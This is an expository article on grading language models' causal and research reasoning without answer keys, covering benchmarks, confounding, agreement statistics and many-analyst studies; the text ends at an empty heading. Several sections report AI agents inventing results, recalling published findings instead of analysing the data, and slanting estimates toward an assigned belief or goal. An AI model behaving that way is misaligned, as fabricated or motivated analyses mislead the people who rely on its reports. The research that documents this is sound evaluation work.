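# Grading causal and research reasoning by language models when there is no answer key

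## Causal questions, research questions and how benchmarks score answers

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare them mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. The rule usually compares each reply with a stored correct answer. This works well for arithmetic and plain facts but badly for many questions about causes and much of research, where several answers may be defensible, the answer depends on assumptions, or nobody yet knows the truth.

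People who build evaluations have responded to the lack of an answer key in five main ways. Some narrow the question until it has one right answer. Others check whether an explanation is coherent, score it against criteria written by experts, ask experts to judge it directly, or wait to see how its predictions turn out and what results it produces. Comparing these approaches requires some terms from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and from educational testing.

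### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark needs a question, a model's response, an answer key (the stored correct answer) and a rule for comparing the response with the key. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is typical. The model writes out a solution to each word problem, and a script extracts the final number and compares it with the number in the key. The model's score is the share of problems on which the two numbers match.

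*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish a task, solving math word problems, from the phenomenon it stands for, multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is a proxy for reasoning, which nobody can measure directly. A high score shows that a model gets the word problems right, but inferring that it reasons requires separate evidence.

Most answer keys take one of a few forms. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list containing the correct answer and some plausible wrong ones, called distractors. In exact match, it has to produce the answer itself, as a word, phrase or number. The same question can often be asked either way. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives the example of asking what heat, light and sound are all forms of. The model can be asked to choose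 among fuel, energy, matter and electricity, or to produce "energy" without seeing any options.

Frederick Kelly introduced multiple choice in 1914 as an efficient, labour-saving test of children's reading, and the US Army tried it on a large scale in 1917. Marking by hand was still slow, so researchers worked with IBM on machines to do it. According to Balepur and colleagues, automatic scoring eventually spread the format through schools and college admissions.

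The attractions for testing language models are much the same. A script can mark thousands of responses at almost no cost, and two laboratories that run it on the same responses get the same score. A developer whose model loses marks can blame an error in the key, but not the grader's taste. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used another language model as a grader, and 13.0% used human ratings. Grading by language models has probably become more common since then. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe it as the dominant way of evaluating language models.

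Requiring answers that are easy to check limits what a benchmark tests. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a science benchmark from OpenAI with one set of short-answer olympiad problems and another of open research tasks. The olympiad set contains less biology than physics or chemistry because biology questions that end in a checkable number or expression are harder to write.

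### Three kinds of causal question

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) explains the kinds of causal question using the example of a student revising for exams. To use invented figures, suppose a school has 200 students, half of them keen on the subject.

| Students | Revise daily | Of these, pass | Do not revise daily | Of these, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
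| Not keen | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 84 (84%) | 100 | 56 (56%) |

**Association** concerns which things occur together. Students who revise daily pass more often than those who don't, by 84% to 56%, a gap of 28 percentage points. Anyone with the table can work this out, and it is useful for prediction because a teacher who learns that a student revises daily has good reason to expect a pass. Statisticians write the probability of a pass among students seen to revise as P(pass | revise).

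**Intervention** concerns what would happen if somebody changed something. If the school got every student to revise daily, how many more would pass than if none did? The 28-point gap is a poor guide, because keen students revise more and would do better anyway. The gap is 10 points both among keen students and among the others. If keenness is the only thing distorting the comparison, daily revision raises the pass rate by 10 points. The notation becomes P(pass | do(revise)), where "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed.

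**Counterfactual** questions are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different. Maya is keen, revised daily and passed. Would she have passed without revising? Even the correct 10-point effect is not enough to answer this. Bucher and Chammartin (2025), in *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe*, sort patients into those a treatment would help, those it would harm, and those who would live or die regardless. The same sorting works for exams. Of every 100 students like Maya, 90 pass if they revise and 80 pass if they do not. If revision harms nobody, 10 of the 90 owe their pass to it. If it exhausts the 10 who fail after revising, and they would all have passed without it, then 20 of the 90 owe their pass to it. So the chance that Maya owes her pass to revision is between 11% and 22%, and adding more students to the table would not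 narrow that range.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges these three kinds of question in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. He holds that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Records of who revised and who passed are enough to answer an association question. An intervention question also requires an experiment or causal assumptions, and Maya's case requires a model of how revision affects individual students.

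### From a causal question to an estimate

Keenness is a confounder in this example because it affects both the supposed cause (revision) and the outcome (passing). This makes the two move together even where neither affects the other. Analysts usually separate three steps when dealing with confounders.

The first step is to state the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis aims to estimate. For example, "Does revision help?" is too vague, but it can be restated as "the difference in pass rate among these 200 students if all revised daily versus if none did", which specifies the population, treatment, outcome and comparison.

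Next comes identification, the argument that, under stated assumptions, the available data determine the estimand. Analysts often set the assumptions out in a causal graph, a diagram in which each variable is a point and each arrow a direct effect, with no loops. The graph for the school has arrows from keenness to revision, from keenness to passing and from revision to passing. A missing arrow is a claim too, namely that there is no direct effect. If this graph is right, the analyst can compute the pass rate under universal revision by taking the rate within each group and weighting it by the group's share of all students:

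P(pass | do(revise)) = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.75

The same sum for no revision gives 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the difference is the 10 points found earlier. The last step, estimation, is this arithmetic or a more elaborate statistical version of it.

This result depends on three assumptions. "Revise daily" has to mean much the same thing for everyone, and each group must contain some students who revise and some who do not. Most importantly, among equally keen students, those who revise and those who do not must be alike in everything else that affects passing. Bucher and Chammartin stress that no statistical test can establish this last assumption, so the researcher has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject. If parents' help drives both revision and passing, the 10-point figure may be wrong, and the table would not show it.

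An effect is also different from a mechanism, the chain of intermediate steps by which a cause produces its effect. Daily revision might work by improving recall, or by calming students so that they sleep before the exam. Either chain could produce the same 10 points. Variables along the chain are called mediators, and they need to be handled differently from confounders. Borger and Ramesh (2025), in *Let's DAG in*, point out that an analyst who wants the total effect should not adjust for a mediator, because that removes the part of the effect that runs through it. An analyst studying the mechanism may want to separate that part from the rest of the effect.

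### A keyed question and an open one

A benchmark could give a model the table from the school example, tell it to assume that keenness is the only confounder, and ask by how many percentage points the pass rate would differ between all students revising daily and none doing so. The correct answer is 10, so a script can mark the response.

Without that assumption, the question becomes whether daily revision improves results at the school, and how. One good response might report an effect of 10 points, warn about parents' help, and suggest testing recall. Another might give no figure and propose assigning revision by lot to next year's students. An experienced statistician could approve of both but would reject a third that gave the effect as 28 points. Grading against the key "10 points, through better recall" would wrongly fail the second response. The question is open-ended, meaning that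 no single stored answer can separate good responses from bad ones.

Published benchmarks contain both kinds. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a yes-or-no question about whether a news report causally links a worker's suspension to a later injury. It also reproduces a question about why a blow to the head left a man unconscious, with a stored explanation about disruption of the brain. Evaluators have scored answers to the second kind by how many words they share with the stored explanation. Yang and colleagues object that two sentences can give the same cause in quite different words.

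### What research reasoning covers

Research reasoning includes causal analysis, as well as choosing a question, designing a study, analysing data, explaining a result and judging someone else's proposal. At the school, that could mean deciding to study revision before class size, planning the random assignment, calculating the 10 points, working out why revision helps, and telling a colleague that her own study is too small to detect an effect.

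Benchmarks differ in how much of this they cover. The research tasks in FrontierScience are self-contained subproblems that should take a scientist at least three to five hours. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) sets whole projects, sometimes with suggestions of what to explore but never with a method. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) goes further and uses problems whose final answers are not known.

Some research tasks have an answer key. For example, a script can check whether a data analysis reproduces a known figure. There is no such reference for grading whether the question was worth asking.

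### Rubrics, judge models and agreement

When there is no answer key, graders usually score a response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. Rubrics come from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish between rubrics that give separate scores for several broad qualities and "atomic" rubrics, which break quality down into small yes-or-no items. For the open question about revision, an atomic rubric might include "names keenness as a confounder" and "says which students the estimate applies to". Each research task in FrontierScience has a rubric worth ten points, and a response needs at least seven to count as a success.

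The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades other models' responses. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge. Because there is no answer key to check the grader against, evaluators generally look at agreement, which is how often two graders, such as a judge model and a human expert, give the same verdict.

Raw agreement is simply the share of verdicts that match. Suppose two graders mark the same 100 yes-or-no criteria.

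| | Grader B: yes | Grader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: yes** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Grader A: no** | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They match on 60 + 15 = 75 criteria, so raw agreement is 0.75. But two graders who never read the responses would match quite often too. If A says yes at random 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, both say yes on 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the criteria and both say no on 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders have covered:

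κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement, which many people find easier. These graders disagree on 25 criteria, compared with the 40 expected by chance.

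Raw agreement overstates graders' reliability most when nearly all verdicts are yes. If a grader says yes to all 100 criteria and the expert says yes to 90, the two agree 90% of the time, but kappa is 0. Raw agreement then mostly reflects the common verdict, though the rare one is often what matters, since a "no" marks a fault in a response. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each verdict separately. In the worked example, the graders agree on 83% of the yes verdicts (60 out of an average of 72.5) but only 55% of the no verdicts (15 out of an average of 27.5).

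Correcting for chance agreement matters in practice because, according to Norman and colleagues, evaluators still tend to validate judge models with raw agreement alone. In their tests on JudgeBench, whose items are labeled for objective correctness, the older model GPT-4o matched the label 66.7% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.31.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction. Suppose two graders each say yes on 95 criteria out of 100 and differ on only 6. Raw agreement is 0.94, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is about 0.37, almost the same as for the pair who differed on 25. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this paradox appears once one verdict makes up more than about 60% of cases, which is common with rubrics. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the raw agreement and the share of yes verdicts.

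## Why many causal and research questions have no single correct answer

An answer key works only if good responses match it and bad ones do not. The argument against keys is that many causal and research questions cannot meet this requirement, however carefully someone writes the benchmark, so a key will fail some good responses, pass some bad ones, or both. The requirement is true almost by definition, but the claim that many questions cannot meet it needs evidence.

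A question can lack an answer key for four reasons, and the school with 200 students illustrates all of them. There are several good ways to find out whether daily revision helps, so one analyst might propose assigning revision at random and another might propose tracking students who change their habits. The estimate that revision raises the pass rate by 10 points depends on an assumption about confounders that the school's records cannot test. The question of whether revising now will raise the students' earnings at 40 has an answer, but nobody knows it yet. Whether the school should pay for revision sessions or smaller classes depends on what it values as well as on what works.

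The remedies differ too. A benchmark's makers can add a missing assumption to the question or wait for an unknown answer to emerge, but waiting will not produce an answer key for a question about priorities. Even when the key is sound, a response can match it through bad reasoning.

### How one table supports two answers

A well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones shows how an answer can depend on an assumption that the data cannot test.

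| | Treatment A: cured | Treatment B: cured |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A has a higher cure rate than treatment B for both small and large stones, but B has a higher cure rate overall. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, arises here because doctors used A, open surgery, mostly on large stones, which are harder to cure. Large stones made up 75% of A's cases but only 23% of B's. As *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out, the cure rate differs by 16 percentage points between small and large stones but by only 5 between the treatments, so the uneven mix of cases can outweigh the difference between the treatments.

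The remedy is the weighting used for the school. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large ones, which gives:

P(cure | do(A)) = 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 0.833

P(cure | do(B)) = 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 0.779

After this adjustment, A is about 5 points ahead. *Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the same adjustment and also favours A. The adjustment treats stone size as a confounder, which is reasonable because size influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, and no treatment can change how big a stone was beforehand.

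The same numbers could come from a different study, in which doctors assigned the treatments at random and the rows record whether patients later developed an infection. "No infection" replaces small stones, and "infection" replaces large ones. In this study, 263 of the 350 patients given A developed an infection, but only 80 of those given B did. Choosing A means accepting its risk of infection too, so the overall rates are the right ones to compare, and B is better by about 5 percentage points. Comparing patients within each row would hide the harm that A does by causing infections.

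The counts alone therefore don't show which treatment is better. The right comparison depends on whether the third variable influences the choice of treatment or results from it, which the counts don't show either. A model given only the counts should ask what the rows mean, or give both answers and state when each applies. A grader using the answer key "A" would mark either response wrong.

We know from the label "stone size" that this variable came before treatment, but an unrecorded confounder, such as patients' general health, could still distort the adjusted figures, as parents' help could in the school example.

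### When many teams analyse the same data

The evidence that competent analysts give different answers comes largely from many-analyst studies, in which organisers give independent teams the same data and question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than light-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players, and nine did not. Estimates of the darkest-skinned players' odds of getting a red card, compared with the lightest-skinned players' odds, ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high, with a median of 31% higher.

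The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, prior beliefs and ratings of one another's work did not readily explain the differences in their results, so discarding the weaker teams would not have produced a single answer. Silberzahn and colleagues also note that the data could show how strongly skin tone and red cards were associated but could not identify a causal effect.

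In a larger study, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries. They asked the teams to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these and supported it in 23. In the other 12, they judged that the data could not test it, an answer that a yes-or-no key would not include. The design choices that Breznau and colleagues could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results.

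These two studies could exaggerate how much results usually vary, because organisers may favour contentious questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts retest one claim from each. The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an inconclusive one in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%. But only 34% of the reanalyses reproduced the size of the effect within a narrow margin. An answer key would have marked most of the reanalyses correct if it recorded only the direction of each effect, but about two-thirds wrong if it required the size to match this closely.

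### AI analysts and the effect of instructions

Language models make such studies cheap, and they let an experimenter control what the analysts expect or want to find. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code. They set up tasks on three datasets:

- the soccer data;
- a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower;
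- a long-running US election survey, used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology.

Each task came with a fixed hypothesis and estimand, such as the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players. The agents decided how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit.

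The agents ran on two of Anthropic's Claude models and two Qwen models, under five personas that differed only in the wording of the prompt. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two were told to search for the analysis most favourable to the hypothesis, and the more extreme prompt made this the main goal, by whatever means. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the analysts, then audited the full record of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

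Runs that passed still disagreed, and on the election survey their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most determined persona than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial.

Those gaps of 34 to 66 points are better understood as a measure of how far a motivated analyst can push a result, often without an auditor objecting, than as the spread among honest analysts. Most of the difference came from the two prompts that told agents to seek support for the hypothesis, while only believing or doubting it made a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the support-seeking prompts and fewer than a quarter of the rest, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

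In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models analyse records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, for a total of 480 runs. They assigned no personas that might give the models a motive to favour a particular result. The instructions specified the final regression, which related the rate of reappointment to the number of appointments. The estimated slope still varied in size and sign across runs, mainly because the instructions didn't specify how to order records and treat missing values. Most runs found no significant relationship, so the conclusion again varied less than the estimate.

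Belief alone can have a larger effect when an agent has many chances to act on it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including the immigration question, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two camps' results barely differed in the first round but diverged in later ones, and the agents then tended to report results that fitted their beliefs. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the one between pro- and anti-immigration researchers in the human study. Reviewers with doctoral-level training examined 40 of the analyses without knowing the agents' beliefs. In 31 of the analyses, a majority of reviewers found no major error.

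### Whether a list of acceptable answers would be enough

A benchmark could in principle store every good answer to a question that has several. For data analyses, that would mean listing the defensible choices in advance. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) gives some evidence of how incomplete such a list can be. It used language models to extract the choices from the code of 204 of the soccer analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by human teams, without a prepared list of categories. This produced 317 forks, or points where analyses could take different paths, with 777 options among them. Seventeen of the forks were both widely reached and seriously contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and then split.

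Bertran and colleagues had sorted their agents' choices into a fixed scheme of 21 categories, and a third of the 1,120 items they extracted did not fit. Balaji and colleagues found that 60% of the forks reached most often had no counterpart in the earlier codebook. A grader who read only the reports would also miss some choices, since 7–9% appeared only in the code. How to calculate standard errors, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, was the fork most closely tied to whether the hypothesis was declared supported. Someone writing an answer key for a question about biased referees might not think to include that choice.

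This is one case study, and the exact number of forks is unreliable, since repeated runs on identical input gave between 281 and 317. But the most heavily used forks reappeared when Balaji and colleagues rebuilt the map from scratch, so the gaps in the earlier scheme are unlikely to be an artefact of a single run.

### Whether the questions were simply vague

Critics of many-analyst studies have a simpler explanation for the spread. They say the organisers asked vague questions and the teams answered different ones. If so, the remedy is to write better questions. The soccer question, for instance, could be about how often dark- and light-skinned players receive red cards, or whether referees treat them differently when they play in the same position and foul equally often. Only the second reading requires statistical adjustment, and it requires a good deal. Analyses that stick to that reading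 give a much narrower range of estimates than the 29 teams did.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration study tested several hypotheses rather than one, because teams could combine at least two measures of immigration with six measures of policy support, from jobs to housing. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. That is a fair defence of the study's design, but it does not refute Engzell's objection.

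How much of the disagreement between analysts comes from vague wording seems to vary by question. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses about trading in a US stock-market fund. For the yearly trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. "Volume" was ambiguous, and the choice to measure it in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. For market efficiency, however, no single choice explained more than 17% of the variation.

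Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) tested the objection directly in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*. They had 146 teams each make three estimates of the effect of a US immigration policy on full-time work.

| Round | What the organisers fixed | Span of the middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The policy, the outcome and the data source | 3.1 points |
| 2 | Also who counted as affected, and whom to compare them with | 4.0 points |
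| 3 | Also the cleaned data | 2.4 points |

The rise in the second round came mostly from teams that did not follow the instructions properly. By the third round the teams used nearly identical samples, yet about three-quarters of the original span remained, and the reduction in variance was not statistically significant. Vagueness does cause disagreement, but removing most of it here did not produce a single answer.

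Bertran and colleagues' runs had a fixed estimand, so the results could not differ because some agents reported a ratio and others a difference. But the agents chose what to adjust for, and an "adjusted" difference depends on that choice, so two agents may still have estimated different quantities under the same name. This matters less in the programming trial, where random assignment makes the two groups alike on average whatever the agents adjust for. The persona gap was widest in that trial, but it came mostly from the hunting prompts, so it is weak evidence about analysts working in good faith.

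More detailed instructions can make answers more similar. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had analyzed the soccer data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result. Benchmarks that fix a reference analysis rely on the same effect.

Disagreement alone does not show that a question lacks a correct answer. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data so that the true association between immigration and attitudes to welfare was zero. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported results that leaned in opposite directions, with a gap about 40% as large as on the real data. Gaps between personas also persisted when Miao and colleagues fixed the target quantity in advance, even though a precisely defined estimand has one true value. The many-analyst studies show that capable analysts often fail to converge on that value, and the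 reviews of the agents' reports suggest that a reader would struggle to tell whose estimate is closest. Outside an experiment with shuffled data, usually nobody knows the true value that an answer key would need.

### Unknown answers and questions about what is worth doing

Graders can use a published result as the answer key, but Gao and Xiao's second experiment shows the risk. For ten published studies from a management journal's archive, AI agents listed possible analyses, discarded those they judged invalid and ran the rest, which gave 1,755 estimates. The agents also reproduced all the original figures. But in two of the studies, none of the analyses they judged valid gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. The agents' judgments may be wrong, so this does not refute the two papers. Still, a model that found no clear effect in that data would lose marks for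 disagreeing with the published result, even though its analysis could be the better one.

Other answers are unknown because nobody has yet done the work to find them, as with the problems in OpenProblemBench. A proof or an experiment may eventually provide the answer, but a developer who wants to grade a model today needs another way to do it.

Questions about what is worth doing would stay open even if we knew every relevant fact. Suppose treatment A cures five more patients in every hundred than treatment B, but A is open surgery and B is less invasive, with a lower risk of complications. One patient might reasonably choose A and another B, and neither would be wrong about the facts. A laboratory faces the same kind of choice between a safe study of a small question and a risky study of a large one, which is one reason experts disagree about research proposals. Some answers are still plainly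 bad, such as a recommendation for either treatment that ignores complications.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Even a correct answer key can reward poor reasoning. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents recalled the published soccer findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. A key based on those findings would have given these agents full marks. Other agents confidently reported results they had invented. The auditor could catch both kinds of case because it had access to the code and intermediate output as well as the final report.

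The kidney-stone question has the same weakness. "Treatment A" is the standard answer to a standard example, so a model may have memorized it. A model could also reach it by always comparing patients within groups, or by guessing, which succeeds half the time. Asking the infection version as well would expose the fixed rule, because the rule gives A again when the correct answer is B. But a paired question like this detects only the shortcuts its writer thought of.

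Agreement among analysts does not reliably indicate good reasoning either. Gao and Xiao had their 150 agents revise their work after written reviews from other agents, and the spread of estimates hardly changed. When they then showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the estimates drew much closer together, largely because the agents copied the reports' methods. A grader who compared only the final numbers could have mistaken this agreement for independent confirmation.

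## Keeping a fixed answer by narrowing the question

When a question has no answer key, an evaluator can narrow it until it has a fixed answer. The evaluator can state the assumptions, fix the estimand, supply the data or ask for a single step of the analysis, and then mark the reply against a stored answer. People who favour this approach accept that it leaves out much of what researchers do, but they argue that an objective score on part of the skill is worth more than a disputed score on all of it.

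### The case for a narrower question

Part of the argument is that the alternatives can be very noisy. In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the method and the direction of the effect in published economics papers. A person labelled 30 of the papers without seeing the models' answers. Agreement (kappa) between the person and the models' consensus was 0.61 for the method but only 0.29 for the direction. The sample deliberately included many papers on which the models had disagreed, so agreement across all the papers is probably better. Even so, when labels are this uncertain, a gap of a few points between two models' scores may be weak evidence that one is more skilled.

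A fixed numerical target can also expose errors that readers miss, because a bad analysis may name a sensible method, run without crashing and read well. In Miao and colleagues' study, for example, reviewers usually found no major error in reports by agents whose results leaned towards their beliefs.

Narrow questions with an answer key are also better at ruling out competence than at establishing it. If a model cannot work out the effect of revision when told that keenness is the only confounder, it is unlikely to manage when it has to find the confounders itself, but even a model that passes may be unable to find them.

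### Early tests and the problem of recall

Early causal benchmarks mostly used yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. CRASS consists of multiple-choice counterfactual questions about short scenarios. Each Corr2Cause question states which of several lettered variables are correlated, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. CLadder turns small causal graphs into stories and covers association, intervention and counterfactuals, with answers calculated from the causal model behind each story. *CausalT5K* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,600 questions for CRASS, 400,000 for Corr2Cause and 10,000 for CLadder.

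In 2024, Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 causal datasets and tasks and argued that models could solve many of them by recall. A model trained on millions of stories about weather doesn't need to reason about causes to say what happens to someone who forgets an umbrella. When a question lists options, a model can also pick the one whose wording best fits the question. The review cites an experiment in which replacing "cats" with the vaguer "pets" in questions about feeding an animal lowered performance. It also cites evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs.

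Some of the answer keys were also ambiguous. If A causes B and B causes C, the answer to "Does A cause C?" should be yes because A is an indirect cause, but the answer is no in a key that records only direct effects.

Yang and colleagues proposed four criteria for better benchmarks, which they considered desirable rather than strictly necessary:

- The questions should concern interventions or counterfactuals, not just correlations.
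- The model should answer freely instead of choosing from a list.
- The benchmark's makers should be able to add factors and make a problem harder without changing its basic structure.
- The setting should be fictional or uninformative, so that a model cannot look up the answer in its memory.

They thought CLadder was perhaps the most advanced causal benchmark of the time, but doubted that telling a model to imagine a self-contained world would stop it from using what it already knew. Corr2Cause uses letters for its variables, which makes recall harder, but the resulting puzzles are so abstract that people might fail them too.

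The second criterion makes it harder to keep an answer key, because free-form answers are harder to mark. Newer benchmarks deal with this by accepting more than one answer, marking the research design separately from the estimate, or using generated data for which a reference estimate can be computed.

### Accepting more than one answer

*CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 "why" questions about real people, places and events, each with at least one accepted explanation. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. A model can answer that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, or that Choi did not become president through a public election. Two annotators looked for further explanations in the facts linked to each question, and only those that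 both found were kept.

GPT-4o then judged whether each response was logically equivalent to any of the accepted explanations. This is answer matching, in which a judge model compares free text with a reference answer. It is easier than grading without a key because the judge only needs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with GPT-4o judging about 68% of its answers correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the usual measures of similarity to the reference text, but GPT-4o accepted only 44–46% of its answers. This supports Yang and colleagues' objection to scoring explanations by shared words, although it relies on GPT-4o's judgments, which Toroghi and colleagues do not report checking against human ones.

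Keeping only the explanations that both annotators found makes the key more reliable but less complete, so a model gets no credit for a good explanation that neither annotator thought of. Matching answers to the key can also miss errors. Toroghi and colleagues found that answers judged correct often contained unsupported factual claims alongside the accepted explanation. The method suits questions about visas and birth dates, where people can list most of the good answers. It would be much harder to apply to a data analysis like the soccer study, which has hundreds of decision points.

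A key can also include "the evidence does not settle this" as a correct answer. CausalT5K has more than 5,000 cases, many of which leave out information needed to judge a causal claim. For those cases, the right response is to decline to endorse the claim and say what is missing, much as some teams did in the immigration study.

Rewarding refusal creates a new shortcut, because a model that rejects every claim will score 50% on a test with equal numbers of valid and invalid claims. Geng and colleagues therefore report separately how often a model accepts valid claims and how often it rejects invalid ones. In one case, the model accepted 40% of valid claims and rejected 96% of invalid ones, so it was avoiding invalid claims largely by rejecting valid ones too.

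### Marking the research design separately

A single mark for the final estimate mixes up two skills: choosing a design that identifies the effect, and carrying out the calculation. Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, mark them separately. Their benchmark has 174 questions on 139 datasets, drawn from 73 published papers and three textbooks. Most of the questions call for one of four standard designs:

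- **Adjustment for measured confounders** is the method used for keenness at the school.
- **Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in a group that received a treatment with the change in a group that did not.
- **Regression discontinuity** uses a cutoff. If pupils who score below 50 in a mock exam must attend revision classes, those who scored 49 can be compared with those who scored 50.
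- **Instrumental variables** use something that changes who gets the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way.

One question is whether voting in a November 2007 city election made people more likely to vote in a January 2008 primary. People who vote in one election tend to vote in others anyway, so comparing voters with non-voters would be misleading. But a campaign had sent letters to randomly chosen households, which led some people to vote in November who otherwise wouldn't have. The correct design uses the letters as the instrument and estimates the effect among people whose November turnout the letters changed.

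For each question, the model fills in a form with the strategy, estimand, treatment, outcome, control variables and details such as the instrument or cutoff. It also gives an estimate and a standard error. The model must include the control variables needed for identification and leave out any that would bias the result, such as mediators, but it may add harmless ones.

The baseline model, GPT-5.3, named the right strategy for 81% of the questions but got the whole design right for only 38%. Its estimate fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval 83% of the time. Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the details of the design and that a score based only on the estimate would hide it.

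The figures may also understate the model's performance, because two recurring errors appear in 52 of the 108 failed designs. In 28 regression-discontinuity questions, the model called the estimand a "local average treatment effect", while the key called it a "conditional average treatment effect". Many economists also use "local" for the effect at a cutoff, so some of these failures may reflect only a difference in vocabulary. If all 28 designs were otherwise correct, accepting the model's label would raise the share of correct designs from 38% to 54%. In another 24 questions, all from a single study of home visits to families with young children, the model mistook an observational study for a randomised trial. This is a real error, but the 24 failures are not independent. The gap between naming a strategy and specifying a design would remain after these corrections, though it may be much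 smaller than the reported difference between 81% and 38%.

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a description of a policy, its setting and the aim of the research, but no data or causal graph, and asks it to propose a study. A judge model compares the proposal with the design of a published study and gives partial credit for each part that matches. The benchmark covers 744 studies, but the main results come from 74 published in 2025, which models were less likely to have seen in training. The best model without extra scaffolding, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 overall and 49.3% on the choice of method.

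The low score for choice of method is hard to interpret. Of the 74 published studies, 42 used difference-in-differences, so a model that proposed it every time would have matched the published method in 57% of cases. Also, one team chose each published method, often because of the data it had, and other methods might have worked just as well. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their benchmark, which stores one design per question even where several are defensible.

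### Generating data with a known structure

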